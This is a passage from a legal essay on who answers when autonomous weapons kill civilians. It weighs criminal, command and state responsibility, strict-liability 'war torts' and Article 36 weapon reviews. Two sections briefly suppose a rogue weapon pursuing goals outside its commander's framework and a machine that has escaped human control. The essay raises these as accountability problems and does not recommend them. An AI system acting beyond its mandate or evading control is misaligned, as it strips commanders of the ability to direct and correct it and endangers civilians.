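McDougall doesn't think this justifies a ban. If states want someone to answer for such deaths, they can amend criminal law by lowering the mental element or by creating a new offence for the officials who approve a weapon. Lowering the mental element might make a scapegoat of someone who did nothing seriously wrong, and an offence aimed at careless officials would still miss the case in which everyone was careful. McDougall leaves that choice to governments. She insists only that states decide whether to prohibit a weapon before they decide whether to punish its use, as they did with every weapon-specific war crime in the Statute.

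This is a strong reply to the last step in Human Rights Watch's argument, because a gap that an amendment could close is not in itself a reason for a ban. It is less reassuring, because the gap McDougall describes remains until the law is amended, and she admits that agreement on new crimes could be "exceedingly difficult" to reach. The United States, Russia and Israel are also not parties to the Rome Statute.

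### Command responsibility

Command responsibility seems to avoid the problem because its mental element is lower. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander can be guilty of failing to prevent or punish crimes they "should have known" about. If a soldier deliberately uses an autonomous weapon to kill civilians, the doctrine applies to the soldier's commander in the usual way. It is much less clear whether it applies when no human subordinate is at fault and the weapon itself caused the harm.

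In *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility* (2020), Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias argue that a weapon can be a subordinate for this purpose. Both were then at the University of Sheffield, and they wrote the article for a NATO research project whose book Liivoja co-edited. They reason that a weapon, like a soldier, works within an organised system of command that limits what it may do. Human Rights Watch objects that a machine cannot commit a crime. Buchan and Tsagourias respond by separating the wrongful act from the guilty mind. In their view, an attack on civilians is wrongful whoever or whatever carries it out, and the commander is responsible for personally failing to prevent it.

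On this view, commanders must learn what their weapons can and cannot do, question the information the weapons give them, and install available updates that would improve their accuracy. If the weapon in the bus example had mistaken civilian vehicles for military ones during an exercise, its commander should have known that it might do so again. Buchan and Tsagourias would probably hold that commander responsible for deploying it without correcting the fault, even without proof of recklessness.

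But their approach fails in the case that worries people most, a rogue weapon pursuing a goal outside its commander's framework. They accept that such a weapon is no longer under effective control, so command responsibility cannot arise. It may also be unreasonable to expect a commander to foresee every way a highly autonomous weapon could react. They say a reasonable commander would not send out a weapon that is untested or beyond control. Yet command responsibility requires both effective control and a failure of care, so it becomes harder to apply the more control a commander gives up.

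The approach is also hard to reconcile with the Queensland group's premise that a weapon is a tool whose user owes the legal duties. If a commander carelessly fires a gun at a bus, the law does not treat the gun as a subordinate, and carelessness alone would not make the commander a war criminal. It would be odd for the same carelessness to become a war crime because the weapon selected the target. A state that wants that result should probably create a new offence openly.

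The question was still unsettled in 2026. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Gerald Mako writes that command responsibility "fails" when applied to autonomous weapons, but later recommends it as a key means of holding people accountable for them.

### Whether human mistakes leave the same gap

Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law, accepts that some deaths caused by autonomous weapons would go unpunished but denies that this problem is unique to them. In a 2023 article in the *Harvard National Security Journal*, he observes that a normally reliable cruise missile will sometimes malfunction and kill civilians, and that the soldier who launched it without suspecting a fault has committed no crime. Nor is a soldier guilty who honestly mistakes a civilian vehicle for an enemy tank. Heller concludes that autonomous weapons should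 worry us only if they leave a larger responsibility gap than human soldiers do, and he expects them to identify targets more accurately.

In her 2025 reply, *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, Bo agrees that a gap already exists but rejects both the comparison between humans and autonomous weapons and the idea that the gap is inevitable. Armed forces mostly combine people and machines, so a single mistake may begin with the person who labelled the training data, pass through the software, and end with an officer who approves a target in seconds. It therefore makes little sense to credit or blame the human or the machine alone. Reliable figures for human error in targeting are also lacking, so nobody can say which gap is larger.

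Heller's point is sound. The ICC would also acquit a tank driver who destroyed the bus by honest mistake, yet Human Rights Watch doesn't propose to ban tanks. But his conclusion depends on a forecast about accuracy, and a lower error rate would not by itself make the remaining errors acceptable. Bo is right that calling something a "mistake" can hide a preventable failure, such as not checking a target profile against local buses.

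Her own solution depends mostly on future court cases. She expects courts to pay more attention to whether people could foresee the risks and whether they failed to supervise the system, but when she wrote, no one had yet been prosecuted for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon.

Neither Heller nor Bo argues against the Queensland group. Bo cites Sanders once, in passing, and has talked with Sanders on the group's podcast about her own work. Among these critics, only McDougall disputes an argument by a named member, McFarland. None of them disputes *Testing knowledge*. Human Rights Watch and McDougall published before it appeared, and the SIPRI report, which also drew on discussions with Massingham and Sanders, cites it with approval.

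## State responsibility and the legal review of weapons

When prosecutors cannot convict anyone for an unlawful attack, its victims may still have a claim against the state that used the weapon. Even Human Rights Watch accepts this, writing in *Mind the Gap* that responsibility could be "assigned relatively easily to the user state" (quoted in Pacholska 2022, *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*). The Queensland group has been more doubtful about this than Human Rights Watch.

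### Attribution and breach

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the general rules in its 2001 Articles on State Responsibility. A state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations.

Attribution looks easy when a state's own forces carry out the attack. The armed forces are an organ of the state, so whatever soldiers do in their official capacity is the state's conduct, even if they exceed their authority or disobey orders. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I confirms this for war by making a party to the conflict responsible for "all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces" and, "if the case demands", liable to pay compensation. The 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare has almost the same wording. Gaeta (2024) explains in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike* that some commentators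 think these provisions cover even what soldiers do as private individuals, because in war it is often unclear in which capacity a soldier is acting.

An attack by an armed group that a state merely supports is harder to attribute to that state. The International Court of Justice requires the state to have had effective control of the operation, while the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia required only overall control of the group. Zigane, in *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence*, prefers the tribunal's test for AI weapons because opaque software makes it very difficult to prove that a state directed a particular violation.

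Even for regular forces, breach is less certain than attribution because it depends on the rule in question. The general law of state responsibility does not require a guilty mind, but a particular rule may depend on what people knew or intended. Pacholska illustrates the problem with a military base that has an automated gun for defence against attackers on foot. At night, villagers fleeing an armed group approach the base carrying machetes for protection, and ignore its lights and spoken warnings. In one version, the commander asks human sentries to check, they wrongly confirm that the villagers are hostile, and the commander authorises fire. In the other, the gun fires without human confirmation or authorisation.

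Pacholska thinks it is defensible to say that the state has broken no rule if the commander who consulted the sentries did everything feasible, because the mistake was honest and reasonable. She cites a 2005 award by the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, which looked for an intention to target civilians or other unlawful conduct before it would blame Eritrea for damage from shelling. She also cites the official positions of Israel, New Zealand and the United States, but describes the support as modest. Gaeta argues instead that a state can break many of these rules, including the ban on attacking civilians, even through an honest and reasonable mistake.

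The Protocol's wording supports Gaeta's reading, because its definition of the war crime includes the word "wilfully" and the basic duty to distinguish civilians from military targets does not. The few existing decisions tend to support Pacholska's. On either reading, a state is in breach if its commander carelessly skipped a feasible check, so state responsibility covers much of the reckless and negligent conduct that the International Criminal Court cannot punish. But if everyone was careful and the weapon still destroyed a bus full of civilians, the families have a legal claim only on Gaeta's reading.

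Pacholska finds a clear breach in the version where the gun fires unprompted, because nobody verified the target. The sentries might well have misjudged the villagers anyway, but a state cannot escape responsibility by arguing that verification would have made no difference.

The technology may also change what counts as a reasonable mistake. According to International Law Blog's *Artificial Intelligence, Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (2026), AI tools can model how damage to one system would spread to electricity, water and telecommunications. A state that owns such tools will find it harder to call the knock-on effects unforeseeable. According to the same post, AI-assisted targeting leaves lawyers less time to review an attack.

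### The group's doubts and the comparison with space

Massingham and Stephens (2022), in *Autonomous Systems, Private Actors, Outer Space and War*, compare autonomous weapons with privately owned spacecraft, because in both cases it can be hard to say whose decision caused the harm. They acknowledge Article 91 and the many military manuals that support the same principle, but write in their policy brief that it is "not clear how State responsibility would work" for an autonomous weapon.

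Massingham and Stephens take their main evidence from Thompson Chengeta, an international lawyer who wrote in 2016 about the ways a state could assume responsibility for an autonomous weapon. Chengeta referred to cases where the weapon ends up "violating protected rights". Massingham and Stephens object that this wording seems to accept the weapon as the violator, when the violator should be the user or whoever decided to use it.

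Massingham and Stephens are right about the wording, which matters because a machine has no obligations to violate. But if the weapon is only a tool, much of their own doubt goes away, because a soldier who launches it is acting for the state, and Article 91 applies as it would to a soldier firing a mortar. They don't say whether attribution or breach is unclear, but their discussion suggests they mean attribution, where the law is more settled.

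Massingham and Stephens also draw a more original comparison with space law. Under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, a state is responsible for "national activities" in space even when a private company carries them out. This makes sense as a way to ensure that someone takes care and pays for damage, particularly since commercial spending made up an estimated 75% of the $370 billion space economy in 2021. But Massingham and Stephens worry about using the same rule to decide who has used force. If a company's autonomous satellite malfunctioned and wrecked another country's satellite, a literal reading of Article VI could mean that the company's home state had committed an armed attack that no human had chosen or even known about.

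They look for an exception in the ICRC's commentary on the Geneva Conventions, which says that a mistake does not start an armed conflict even if the state is responsible for it. They admit that the limits of this exception are unclear. It is hard to call an accident a mistake if the state never required a failsafe, and there is no state practice on attributing an autonomous act by a space object.

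The lesson for weapons is that the threshold for making a state pay for damage should differ from the threshold for treating it as an aggressor. A state might accept a wide duty to compensate if doing so did not also mean admitting an act of war.

Massingham and Stephens propose three remedies:

- **Stronger domestic law** on the deployment of autonomous devices, especially in space. A government can do this without waiting for other countries, though it would be writing the rules for its own armed forces.
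- **Military diplomacy**, in which armed forces agree on how to interpret one another's intentions and set aside safe zones for autonomous systems. The 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on incidents at sea is an encouraging precedent, because the two navies kept to it through years of hostility.
- **Collective or "team" responsibility**, which would exist alongside state responsibility and criminal law and deal with errors without blaming individuals.

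Team responsibility suits a failure that began with a data labeller and ended with a hurried officer, but it is the least developed of the three proposals. The brief does not explain who belongs to the team, what its members would owe or which body would decide. Victims who want someone condemned would also gain little from a scheme designed to avoid individual blame.

Other members have continued to work on the problem. In 2024 the University of Queensland published a workshop report on responsibility for military autonomous systems by Sanders, Rosia Cavdarski and Liivoja. In 2025 McKenzie and Samuli Haataja published *'The computer did it, not me!'*, a chapter on allocating responsibility for autonomous cyber operations. Haataja had already argued, in the Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law*, that the software used in such operations is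 best regarded as a tool people use. The difficult case is the automatic "hack-back", which strikes at systems in another country in response to an intrusion. People who plan an offensive operation generally know its expected effects in advance, but a lawful hack-back would require the software itself to make complex legal and factual assessments.

### Whether the strike is the state's own act

Boutin (2022), in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, sets out the doubt about attribution most carefully. She argues that a state can act only through people, so some human conduct must have contributed to the breach. Where an operator uses an AI system as a visual aid, that conduct is the operator's. Where an air-defence system fires automatically, or an operator cannot really question its recommendations, Boutin looks to the commanders and officials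 who chose to deploy it. The human link might be too weak only with a hypothetical future machine that had escaped human control altogether. Even then, she suggests, lawyers could treat the machine as an agent acting under the state's direction, though she is uneasy about implying that it is a legal or moral subject. She concludes that states face no "responsibility gap".

Gaeta reaches the same result but rejects the reasoning. If the decision to deploy an air-defence system is enough to make its strikes the state's conduct, the decision to deploy a more advanced machine should be enough too. More fundamentally, the International Law Commission deliberately left causation out of attribution. Roberto Ago, whose reports shaped the rules, regarded attribution as a legal operation that has nothing to do with natural cause and effect. A strike is the state's conduct if the person who launched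 the weapon was performing a function of the state. Gaeta calls suggesting otherwise "a dangerous intellectual exercise", because governments already reveal little about their attacks and could then blame software that nobody can explain.

Gaeta has the better argument. She is responding to Boutin, but her argument also answers most of Massingham and Stephens's concerns. It starts from the Queensland group's own premise that the weapon is a tool, so the group could give up its doubt about attribution without abandoning anything else it has argued.

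Pacholska agrees that AI creates no unique problem for state responsibility, since the commander's decision to use the weapon is already an act of the state. She still suggests that future law might treat a fully autonomous weapon as the state's agent, because it seems unfair for a commander to face military justice when a thoroughly reviewed weapon malfunctions in the conditions it was tested for. The worry is reasonable, but the proposal looks unnecessary because a state can owe compensation for an attack without punishing the officer who ordered it.

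A state could still plead *force majeure*, meaning that an irresistible force or unforeseen event left it unable to comply. Pacholska notes that lawyers usually treat a simple mechanical malfunction this way, but that overlooking a design flaw could make the state responsible for an inadequate legal review. Gaeta doubts that a state could easily meet the defence's strict conditions after an autonomous weapon hit the wrong target.

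### Compensation without proof of fault

Crootof's proposal in *War Torts* (2016) would make these disputes matter less. A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can claim compensation, and Crootof wants international law to recognise "war torts" alongside war crimes. States would be strictly liable for their autonomous weapons, so victims would not have to show that anyone had been careless. She compares this to liability under domestic law for keeping dangerous animals. Having to pay for every accident would give states a reason to use the weapons less often as well as more carefully.

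Crootof's main historical example involves Aegis, the system that Liivoja and colleagues cite as evidence that users can be confident about an automated weapon. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. In her account, Aegis mislabelled the airliner as a fighter, and the crew authorised the attack despite data suggesting the aircraft was no threat. The United States agreed in 1996 to pay the families $61.8 million but never admitted fault. Crootof infers that governments object less to paying than to moral blame, and might accept a form of liability that did not label them criminals.

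That is plausible, and the United States has long made voluntary payments to civilians its forces have harmed. But voluntary payments leave the government free to choose whom it pays and how much. Crootof defines a war tort as a serious violation of humanitarian law, so if Pacholska is right that an honest and reasonable mistake does not violate that law, the most deserving victims would still have no claim. A treaty on strict liability would have to base the duty to pay on the harm itself. Boutin, who thinks states should debate the idea, says it would need new rules.

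Every version is weak on enforcement. When Crootof wrote, only 72 of the 193 UN member states accepted the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, and four of the five permanent members of the Security Council did not. She proposes a special tribunal with independent representatives who could sue on behalf of victims. Zigane points out that under the existing rules any state may invoke responsibility for breaches of the fundamental rules of humanitarian law and take lawful measures in response, such as suspending arms exports. Alliances and commercial interests make governments reluctant to do so.

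### The legal review of a weapon

A state also has duties before anyone is hurt. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires each party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Boutin argues that states must design systems to comply with the law from the start, and that a state is already in breach if it continues to develop a system after learning that the system cannot comply. A state that buys the system from a company must still test it and ask how it works.

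The Protocol prescribes no procedure, but reviewers usually begin by deciding whether the item is a weapon, means or method of warfare. Boutin thinks software that only recommends targets can qualify. Reviewers then check whether a treaty specifically bans the item and whether it is unlawful in itself. Finally, they consider how the armed forces intend to use it and what restrictions it needs. Reviewers might approve the Harpy, for instance, on condition that operators first check for civilian radar.

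The final stage is short for a rifle, because the soldier chooses the target and the reviewer can leave the rules on attack to training and orders. An autonomous weapon's software does part of the soldier's work, so the reviewer has to know how well the weapon recognises targets, in which surroundings, and what it does when its sensors give unclear information. Copeland, Liivoja and Sanders discussed the usefulness of reviews for such weapons in a 2022 article in the *Journal of Conflict and Security Law*.

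Testing provides most of the evidence in a legal review, but it has statistical limits. A weapon that misidentifies one target in a hundred has about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of getting through 300 independent tests without a mistake. Testers need proportionately more trials to rule out rarer errors with the same confidence, about 3,000 for an error rate of one in a thousand. These figures hold only if the tests resemble the battlefield, which an enemy will try to make unfamiliar. At a 2018 discussion during the UN talks, a speaker named Hagström said that perfect predictability is impossible for autonomous weapons and stressed extensive testing and competent operators, according to Digital Watch's *Article 36 reviews and emerging technologies* (2018).

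In 2023, McFarland and Zena Assaad examined the hardest case, a weapon that continues to learn after deployment. Reviewers can assess a weapon only as it is at the time of the review. If it later changes how it recognises a tank, it is no longer the weapon they approved, and their test results may not apply to it. They could repeat the review after each significant change, but they would have no time to do so if the weapon adapted during an attack. The audience at the 2018 discussion had raised the same problem, that a legal review cannot be carried out "in situ".

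A state could approve a learning weapon with its learning switched off, or allow it to change only within limits that reviewers have tested. If neither is possible, the reviewer cannot determine whether its use would be lawful, and the safest reading of Article 36 is that the state should not deploy it. This reading fits the group's view of unpredictable weapons.

### Whether national reviews are enough

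Australia and members of the group have tried to improve reviews by bringing together the people who conduct them. The first expert meeting was in Sydney in March 2023. The Australian Defence Force convened the second there in April 2024. Copeland, then a colonel, chaired it, and experts from eight states attended, according to the opening of the meeting's report, quoted in barnoldlaw's *Weapons* (2024). The third was in Geneva in March 2025. Its stated aim was to improve reviews through "voluntary sharing", and government experts spent the first day presenting their national practices, according to Copeland and Liivoja's *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025).

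HLS PILAC's *Legal Review of Weapons in the Context of Decentralized Development* (2026) records a separate exchange that the ICRC held in Kyiv in April 2026 on weapons that many scattered developers design and modify. Such development may prove as difficult for legal review as machine learning. If a workshop near the front installs new targeting software on a drone, this may change the drone as much as machine learning would, and the reviewers in the capital may never hear of it.

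The campaign group Article 36 doubts that reviews can do what some governments expect of them. It called better reviews and the sharing of procedures "welcome and necessary" but argued that national reviews are not enough for autonomous weapons, and that only a multilateral agreement can set clear boundaries for every state (Article 36, 2016).

Part of this objection concerns how reviews work. Each state judges its own weapons, usually in secret, and two states could reach opposite conclusions about the same weapon. The United States and Israel are not parties to the Protocol, although the United States reviews its weapons under its own policy. More meetings might reduce these problems, but the objection is also that reviewers can apply only existing law, which meetings cannot change. If international law does not require meaningful human control over each attack, no reviewer can reject a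 weapon for lacking it. A treaty would not replace reviews, since somebody would still have to decide whether a particular weapon met its terms.

Members of the group concede much of this in their own texts. In the 2020 scenario by Liivoja, Massingham and colleagues, the weapon has already passed its legal review, but using it in a crowded city is still legally problematic. Massingham and Stephens go further, writing that the general rules do not account for all the potential capabilities of AI, that autonomous weapons could have their own specific regulation, and that uncertainty, much of it about accountability, is "stifling these discussions".
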